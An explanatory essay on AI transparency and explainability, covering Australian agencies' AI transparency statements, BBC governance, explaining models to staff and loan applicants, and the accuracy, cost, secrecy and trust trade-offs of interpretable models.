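Australia requires most federal agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI. In *AI Transparency*, Bano and Zowghi (2026) analysed 92 of these statements to find out whose needs they meet. They classed stakeholders by how much risk AI-supported decisions pose to them, how much control they have over those decisions, how involved they are, and what they need to know. For example, a bank's loan applicant would face high risk and have little control, while its head of lending would have a lot of control and little personal risk. They then turned the government's criteria for the statements into a scoring scheme and used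 it to judge how well both the criteria and the statements suited each class.

Most agencies complied with the required structure and consistently met the criteria that serve people with control. The government set fewer criteria that matter most to people with high risk and little control, and agencies addressed those with less substance. An agency could therefore answer every question and still tell these people very little. Bano and Zowghi call the result a "Transparency Illusion".

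ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, says in its statement that it does not let AI deal directly with the public or significantly affect them "without human oversight or involvement", according to the copy that ANU Cybernetics hosts. This answers the government's question, but a person under investigation cannot tell from it whether software picked out her case before an official looked at it.

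In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), Pan, Gong and colleagues examined the wording of 101 statements. Every statement discussed compliance with regulations, in about eight separate passages on average, but only 41% explained what the agency meant by AI. The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, but a standard formula based on word and sentence length put them at a reading level of about two years of university. That is the same level as mobile app privacy policies, which are nearly nine times as long.

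None of the statements passed a test for simple words, and only 5% passed one for avoiding jargon. The first test was harsh, since the language model used for scoring flagged words such as "assess" and "prepare", and only 6% of other government documents passed. The jargon result is more worrying, because a reader who does not know what "human-in-the-loop" means cannot tell whether an official will look at her case.

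Pan and colleagues found no transparency statement for 72 of the agencies they considered in scope. ADM+S, a research centre, counted 30 missing in *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), though the government considered those agencies out of scope. The centre also found that very few agencies provided a clear, direct link to their statement. It wants the government to collect the statements in one place and to rewrite the standard so that agencies cannot comply only "formally".

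In 2025, the agency that runs Australia's disability insurance scheme invited bids for technology to "accurately predict support needs", according to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*. People's care depends on such predictions, but the agency had not published a statement, which the policy encouraged but did not require it to do.

### Who inside the organisation is responsible?

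Staff at an organisation that wants to inform its audience may still disagree about what that involves. In late 2023, Cools interviewed 22 BBC staff and ran a workshop with six participants for *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (2025). Cools wanted to know what teams did with the BBC's written principles on transparency. Most of the discussion was about the software that recommends programmes to viewers, because the BBC did not let staff use generative AI in their work at the time.

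Each team understood transparency in terms of its own job. Editors wanted to be sure recommendations met editorial standards. They had seen the software suggest a light-hearted programme about liposuction after a serious documentary on eating disorders. Data scientists wanted to understand and improve their algorithms, and kept logs of their decisions for other teams to check. Designers worked on labels such as "Why you're seeing this". Lawyers looked for compliance, and dealt with a large technology company that would not disclose how its tool worked. Managers tended to think of liability and reputation.

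These aims are compatible, but nobody clearly had the job of bringing them together. Different interviewees said the editorial policy team, the responsible AI team or the legal department was in charge. One said that "everyone's responsibility leads to nobody's responsibility". Another said some colleagues didn't think about explaining their use of AI until they had a prototype. By then it is harder to choose a simpler model or to record why the team rejected one.

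In January 2024 the BBC introduced a governance framework with working groups and committees to review uses of AI. Cools recommends it as a model for other organisations. The interviews ended before the BBC introduced it, so they show why the BBC needed such a framework but not whether it worked.

### Explaining a model to the staff who use it

*Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) follows three projects in which staff had to work with models that were hard to understand. An Australian state's revenue office used one to predict which landowners would fall behind on their tax. A hospital emergency department piloted one that warned nurses when a waiting patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An American conglomerate used one to check the safety policies of about 80,000 new contractors a year.

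Much of the explaining took place between people. The tax officers did not understand what a 90% probability meant, and the data scientists did not know what three late payments meant in practice. A business architect at the revenue office and a clinical director at the hospital each translated for both sides. To avoid overwhelming doctors and nurses, the hospital's data scientists also introduced their model gradually, starting with variables the staff already used.

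Some of these conversations changed what the experts believed. Nurses had treated a pulse above 120 as a sign of sepsis and one of 119 as safe, but the data showed that such cut-offs missed many cases. The revenue office learned that some people under 35 did not respond to its letters because it had their old addresses. It switched to email, and more of them paid on time. Those taxpayers benefited although nobody had explained the model to them, so people exposed to a model can sometimes gain from transparency that reaches only the staff.

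The conglomerate's tool seems the best designed of the three. For each safety requirement, it highlights the few words in the contractor's document that led to its decision. A reviewer can check those words and overrule the tool if it is wrong, and the data scientists use the corrections to retrain the model. A contractor who disputes the result gets a second human reviewer. In an early trial, the tool exposed mistakes by the manager who had written the criteria.

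The revenue office's explanations are less convincing. Its model combined a neural network with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the team used the forest to show which features mattered. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count this as a gain in explainability. But suppose the forest gives a taxpayer a risk of 0.3, the network gives 0.9, and the office averages them to 0.6. The officer then sees the forest's reasons for a low risk, even though the network rated the taxpayer as high risk.

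### A document for each audience

Several groups have proposed layered disclosure, in which an organisation provides a separate document or level of detail for each audience. Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, argued that transparency rules had left technologists to work out how to comply, and that technologists should begin with the people who need the information. A BBC designer drew up four levels, from "basic information" to specialist access to raw data.

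Chen (2024), in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, reports on a meeting in Singapore that divided disclosures by audience. Users would get a notice that AI is involved, basic information about the data and the model, a description of its risks, and a way to give feedback. Deployers would get the details, and regulators would get evidence of compliance. The scheme has no separate category for people affected by an AI system's decisions. In Chen's example, a bank refuses Alice a loan, and Chen treats her as a user of the bank's system.

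Smith and Luka (2026), in *Transparency in Generative AI Systems*, a guide for managers that Google funded, compare the layers to the documents for a building: occupants need signs and exits, operators need blueprints, and inspectors need compliance reports. Both also worked on the November survey. (Their guide states that 32% of end-users had accessed a model card. The survey paper describes the same share as merely aware of them, so the number of actual readers is probably lower.)

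Few of these ideas are supported by evidence from their intended readers. Triage nurses helped to design the sepsis screen, and the conglomerate's reviewers use and correct their tool at work. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed only 11 people, mostly builders and managers and no taxpayers, patients or contractors, and did not measure whether the explanations improved anyone's judgement. At the BBC, a data scientist was sure that most viewers "just want the content", but Cools did not ask any viewers. The two Australian studies of wording and content analysed texts without showing them to citizens, and the layered schemes from Singapore and from Smith and Luka are proposals.

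The main exception concerns loans. For *Credit where credit is due* (2025), the FCA, the British regulator, ran an online experiment in which consumers saw different kinds of explanation for credit decisions and tried to spot errors. Some errors came from wrong data about the borrower and others from a flaw in the algorithm's logic. The kind of explanation made a significant difference, but its effect depended on the kind of error. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data that the algorithm had used made wrong data harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. A bank would have been unlikely to predict this, which is a good argument for testing explanations on users. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, lists evaluating whether users adequately understand information as a separate measure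 from adapting it to different roles and languages.

### One refusal in three versions

Suppose the bank knows the following about its model and the applicant with a risk score of 0.62. She would have scored 0.45, below the cut-off of 0.5, if she had lived at her address for two years. Her file shows debts of £9,000, according to a credit agency. To measure the model's errors, the bank once lent to a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores, and 2,000 of them repaid. The model would have refused 80 of those 2,000 (4%), with no difference between men and women. But it would have refused 26 of the 200 who had moved in the previous two years (13%) and only 54 of the other 1,800 (3%). Loan officers overturn 1% of the model's refusals.

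The applicant's letter might read:

> We refused your application because you have lived at your address for less than two years. If you had been there for two years and nothing else were different, we would have accepted you. A credit agency told us that you owe £9,000. If that is wrong, or if you would like a member of staff to reconsider, please reply to this letter.

The loan officer's screen might show:

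> The applicant's score is 0.62, which leads to a recommendation to refuse the loan. The main reason is that she has lived at her address for less than two years. With two years there, her score would be 0.45. The model wrongly refuses 13% of good borrowers who have moved recently and 3% of other good borrowers. Before you confirm the refusal, it would help to check how she paid her bills at her last address.

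The auditor's file might contain:

> We lent to a random sample of applicants regardless of score. The model would have refused 80 of the 2,000 who repaid (4% of men and 4% of women). It would have refused 13% of the 200 who had moved within two years (95% confidence interval roughly 8% to 18%) and 3% of the rest. Officers overturn 1% of refusals.

Every statement in the three versions is true. The letter is the easiest to act on, but it leaves out that the model is wrong more than four times as often about good borrowers who have just moved. That is the applicant's best argument for asking the bank to reconsider. A lender that thinks only about giving reasons would never include it, because it is not a reason for the refusal, but the bank could add it in one sentence. The letter does mention the £9,000, but given the FCA's result, the bank should not assume that this will help her notice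 a mistake, and should test the letter on people whose files contain one.

The officer's version leaves out that the 13% comes from only 200 people, but this does little harm because 8% would also justify a second look. The screen also leaves out the debts and where the figure came from, which is more serious. If the agency has mixed her up with her namesake, nothing on the screen will prompt the officer to check, even though the correct figure might bring her score below 0.5.

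The auditor's version leaves out the applicant, so it cannot reveal a mistake in her file. It is also the only one of the three to show that staff disagree with the model just 1% of the time. An auditor who sees that figure beside the 13% would ask whether officers are checking the history of people who have moved or just confirming the screen's recommendation. The applicant would want to know the 1% figure too, because the letter invites her to ask for a human decision but leaves it out.

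The bank could keep the letter short and still let her find this out by telling her where to get the auditor's figures and which version of the model they describe. The figures would leave out her personal details, and a consumer adviser could read them for her. The bank would have to update all three documents whenever it retrained the model, or the officer might use an error rate that no longer applied.

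## What does an organisation give up to make its AI explainable?

Keeping all three documents up to date takes staff time, but organisations usually give stronger reasons for explaining less. They may fear that a model people can understand will make more mistakes, that explanations will slow the system down, or that disclosure will help competitors and fraudsters. How much they actually give up depends on the kind of data they use and who receives the information.

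### Accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that boosted trees and neural networks often do no better than much simpler models on data like loan records, where each feature already means something to a person. She called it a myth that an accurate model for such data has to be complicated. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on the same data. Understanding the models brought larger gains, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could correct.

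Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but an algorithm called CORELS found three rules that were about as accurate on data from a Florida county. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 factors has a 73% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), while a form with three has a 3% chance. Anyone can also see and object to the fact that the rules treat young men differently from young women.

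CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. Suppose a list of three rules gets 34% of cases wrong and a list of ten gets 30% wrong. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.37 and 0.40, so the algorithm picks the short list. If λ is 0.005, they are 0.355 and 0.350, and it picks the long one. Whoever sets λ decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation.

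More recent comparisons support Rudin on consumer lending but not everywhere. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 types of model on 51 datasets. One was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which adds up a curve for each feature and tables for some pairs of features, so a person can look up the effect of each. The scores below give the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad case as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5.

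| Data | Linear model | EBM | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.981 |

On the consumer credit data, the best model orders only two more pairs in every 1,000 correctly than the EBM does. The linear model does clearly worse because it can only fit a straight line to each feature. A traditional scorecard assigns points to each band of values, so it can roughly follow a curve and would probably score between the linear model and the EBM.

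Even a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot to a large lender. If a bank makes 100,000 loans a year and a more accurate model avoids one default per 1,000 loans, at a loss of £5,000 each, the bank saves £500,000. The bank keeps that money, but its applicants bear much of the harm from a worse explanation.

The strongest evidence against Rudin comes from other kinds of data and from newer models. In predicting a physical property of proteins, the EBM's error was 4.23 and the best model's was 2.91. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports the latest TabArena standings, which cover 99 methods. The standings use Elo ratings, in which a model with a 400-point lead should win on about 91% of datasets. The top model has 1,957 points, the best version of LightGBM 1,411, the best EBM 1,254 and the best linear model 988. At these ratings, LightGBM should beat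 the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and the top model should beat the EBM on 98%.

The leaders are tabular foundation models, large neural networks already trained on many other tables. A bank gives such a model its past loans and a new application, and the model predicts the outcome without further training. Rudin could not have included these models in 2018, and they are harder to follow than boosted trees.

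Elo ratings count narrow and wide wins equally. The standings also give each method's "improvability", which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the method's own, averaged over the datasets. Improvability is 21% for the EBM and 17% for LightGBM. The same calculation gives the EBM only 1% to 2% on the three consumer lending datasets in the table, but almost 50% on the Polish bankruptcies. The newest models may have widened the gap in consumer lending since 2025, but so many different methods score about the same that there may be little room for improvement.

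These benchmarks also cannot test Rudin's argument about the electricity grid, because they keep the data fixed. In practice, a bank can correct its data when it notices a problem, and its customers change. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a model made of curves and pairs. They removed a region from each of 40 datasets, so that the models had to predict for cases unlike those they had trained on. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, which could matter to a bank that starts lending to a new group of customers. However, the researchers were testing their own design. It uses every possible pair of features, so a model with 20 features has 190 pairs, which is a lot for anyone to read.

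Finding a good simple model can take more work than training a complicated one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which would work best. A bank therefore has to try several. Methods that search for very short models also took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". Rudin accepts that such models need more computing and expertise, but thinks that when decisions are important, a flawed model costs more than the extra work.

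### Why images and language are different

Simple models suit loan data because people have already decided which facts matter, such as income, defined them and recorded each as a number. A single pixel in a scanned payslip has no such meaning. If the scan shifts slightly to the left, pixel values change across the image although the income stays the same, so a scorecard that gave points for each pixel would be useless.

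A scorecard that gave points for each word would give the same total to "the bank owes the applicant" and "the applicant owes the bank". To tell them apart, a model has to learn how words combine, and there are far too many combinations for a person to list. A short list of rules also can't answer a customer's questions in fluent prose. Rudin acknowledges that deep neural networks brought major gains in image recognition, but she thinks developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy.

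A bank can still limit the part of the decision that nobody can follow. A neural network could read the payslip and output "income: £30,000", and the bank could then use a scorecard to decide. A clerk can check the figure against the payslip in seconds, and the applicant can see how many points she got for it. This doesn't work if the bank wants the network to judge something that has no agreed measure, such as whether a business plan is convincing.

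### What finance professionals say they need

Between April and November 2025, Evite and colleagues interviewed twenty people who worked with AI in finance, mostly in Europe, and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain their order. Most treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites. One said a client who got a wrong answer would never use the tool again. Another, who certifies AI systems, said financial firms would not get approval for a system without explainability. Some people ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted, so the rankings mean little without the reasons people gave.

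How much accuracy a bank has to give up also depends on its regulator. Two people at one bank said that European supervisors do not allow neural networks or complex boosted models to make decisions. A vendor said regulators in Asia rarely asked how a model worked. A developer described a project there in which a model used data such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app or used cash machines. The bank increased its number of credit-card customers by 40%.

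Colleagues would use a system only if they found it easy to understand. The developer of the Asian model showed SHAP charts to the business team, who did not understand them because they were used to regression coefficients, which give each feature one fixed weight for everybody. He had to label each feature's effect by hand as "linear", "inverse" or "complex". Another interviewee also found SHAP's output not intuitive enough for users, and had language models reword the values. Evite and colleagues mention an experiment in which SHAP increased finance managers' trust, but increased trust doesn't show that the managers understood the output.

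Evite and colleagues call accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding a "trilemma", which is slightly misleading. The interviewees mostly expected a system to have all three and did not describe having to pick two, although some would accept slightly lower accuracy for a model they could explain. The sample was small and nobody checked the accounts, so the interviews are better evidence of the interviewees' concerns than of what banks have given up.

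### Time and computing power

The interviewees usually ranked speed and cost lower, but both limited what they could do. A project manager was happy to start a job in the evening and collect the results in the morning. Another warned that staff would go back to typing if a tool took an hour.

An explanation can take much longer than the decision it explains. If a model scores a case in 10 milliseconds and the explanation requires 2,000 queries to the model, running them one after another takes 20 seconds. That is fine for a refusal letter but too long for checking a card payment while the customer waits. Running 100 queries at a time cuts the wait to 0.2 seconds but does not reduce the amount of computing. A bank that explained each of 5 million payments a day would need 10 billion queries, which would keep nearly 1,200 processors busy day and night. If it blocked one payment in 1,000 and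 explained only those, a single processor would need about 28 hours for a day's explanations, so two would be enough.

The computing power needed to produce an explanation also depends on the method. One developer in the interviews said that searching for a counterfactual for a big model takes a great deal of it. With a scorecard, the explanation takes almost none.

In medicine, waiting for a complete explanation can do harm. Ramachandram and colleagues describe radiologists reading scans of stroke patients, for whom every minute matters. The researchers note that hospitals often choose a quick, limited explanation over a complete one that would delay treatment. The complete explanation could still be useful later, when doctors review cases that went wrong. The researchers also think that some low-stakes uses need no explanation at all.

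### Reasons for keeping information back

An organisation that can explain its system may still want to keep parts of it secret, most often to protect trade secrets. Rudin points out that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could use a simple model for free. But the secret may not be worth protecting. According to its documentation, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. On the Florida data, it was no more accurate than a model made of three rules.

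Secrecy can also hide faults. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a proprietary model from BreezoMeter that rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out why. Rudin admits that BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been required to disclose it. Yet disclosure does not always ruin a business, since IBM published far more about its model than its rivals did and still sells it.

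AI developers also face lawsuits over their training data. Meta's February 2023 paper on its first Llama language model listed Books3, a collection that included pirated books, among its sources. Writers cited this when they sued Meta that July. The paper on the next version, published the same month, mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Meta won the main copyright claim in 2025, but Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a similar case. The legal risk is real, but it is a poor argument for secrecy, because secrecy also withholds information from people with valid claims. A company can also describe its data in some detail without listing every document, and the EU already requires a public summary.

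Privacy is a better reason to withhold an explanation, because explanations can expose people who never agreed to be part of them. If a bank justifies a refusal by showing the applicant similar past borrowers, she might recognise a neighbour. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) shows that explanations based on gradients can also help someone work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. But other people's privacy is no reason to withhold the applicant's own data from her, or to withhold error rates for large groups. People in a village could identify the only applicant over 80 from a table of refusals, but they can't identify anyone from a rate for 200 people.

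Customers could game some of the newer features in credit models. If they knew that the Asian bank counted app logins, they could log in every morning without becoming safer borrowers. Evite and colleagues cite research in which details such as a customer's email provider helped to predict default about as well as a credit bureau's score. Such a feature could become useless once everyone knew that lenders used it.

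Rudin replies that if people can game a system, its designers probably measured the wrong thing. This is convincing for debts, since paying them off does make a borrower safer. It is much less convincing for fraud, where the people who study the rules are trying to break them. If a thief learns that a bank checks only payments of £500 or more, he can split £5,000 into 11 smaller ones. A bank therefore has good reason to keep its fraud thresholds secret, but that does not justify hiding why it refused someone a loan.

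Explanations can also weaken security, because they can reveal information about a model or its data that the decisions alone would not. The risk depends on how much detail the organisation gives and how often. A letter with a few reasons reveals little, but a public website that returned exact attributions for any number of invented applications could help someone copy the model or find its weak points. The bank can reduce the risk without refusing explanations altogether, by limiting requests and rounding the figures.

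### Does admitting to AI use cost trust?

Organisations may also worry about how people will react to learning that AI was involved at all. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a company 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that a human had reviewed the output, or that AI had only helped with proofreading, did not prevent the loss of trust.

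Schilke and Reimann found the effect whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a message and found a similar "AI penalty" both when AI had written it and when AI had only assisted. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* describes a study in which readers trusted news articles less when labelled as AI-generated, even though they rated the articles as accurate and fair.

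But the penalty is not universal. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), the effect in advertising was positive in some cases and negative in others, and the evidence on disclosure comes only from American, Dutch and British samples. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study of research abstracts in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about who had written the text. A disclosure settled the question and made the abstract seem more trustworthy. People who already suspect that AI was used may therefore react differently to disclosure than people who had not thought about it.

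A loss of trust is not always bad. If a professor grades essays carelessly with AI, his students are right to trust him less.

Still, the penalty gives organisations a reason to stay silent, even though Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. If disclosure lowered trust in a company by 16 points and exposure lowered it by 24, staying silent would lose less trust on average unless the chance of exposure was above two thirds. A legal duty to disclose would stop honest companies from losing customers to competitors that keep quiet, though it would not remove the penalty. The EU already imposes such a duty on the bank's chatbot.

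### How to give up less

Many objections to disclosure apply only to public disclosure. A bank can show an auditor its exact parameters, fraud thresholds and customer records in confidence, and the auditor can publish a conclusion about whether the model works and treats people fairly. This protects trade secrets and privacy and gives fraudsters little help. It could also ease the dispute over training data, since an auditor could check the full list of works privately and tell an author whether a developer had used her book.

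When an organisation gives an auditor confidential access, the public has to trust the auditor, as with METR's heavily redacted work at Anthropic. That trust is easier to justify if the auditor chooses what to inspect and can publish unfavourable findings. Confidential access also does little for an applicant who has been refused and still needs to know why.

Explaining individual decisions takes far less time if an organisation reviews only the contested ones in detail. If a bank refuses 10,000 people a year and a full review takes half an hour, reviewing every refusal would take 5,000 hours. If 300 of those people object, reviewing only their cases would take 150 hours. The bank must store each application and the version of the model that scored it, because the reasons might differ under a retrained model.

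But people object only if they suspect a mistake. An applicant whose file contains the debts of someone with the same name might never complain if her letter didn't mention them. Every letter still needs the main reasons and the data behind them, which American and EU law largely require anyway. The bank should also review a random sample of refusals that nobody contested. Reviewing a hundred would take only another 50 hours and could reveal mistakes that the applicants had no way to notice.

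To find out whether a simple model would be enough, a bank can start with one, gradually move to more complex models and measure the improvement at each step, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends. If the bank starts with 500 trees, it may never learn that 20 curves would have done nearly as well.

Rudin suggested two rules that would make organisations do this for important decisions. The stricter one would ban a model that nobody can follow if an interpretable one performs equally well. It would be hard to enforce, because a bank could point to a lead of 0.867 to 0.865 and say the models were not equal. Under the milder rule, an organisation that introduced such a model would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The bank could still choose its 500-tree model, but its regulator could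 see how little accuracy it had gained and ask whether that justified losing a clear explanation. An organisation might make the simple model look worse by putting little effort into it, so the regulator or an auditor should be able to try to build a better one from the same data.
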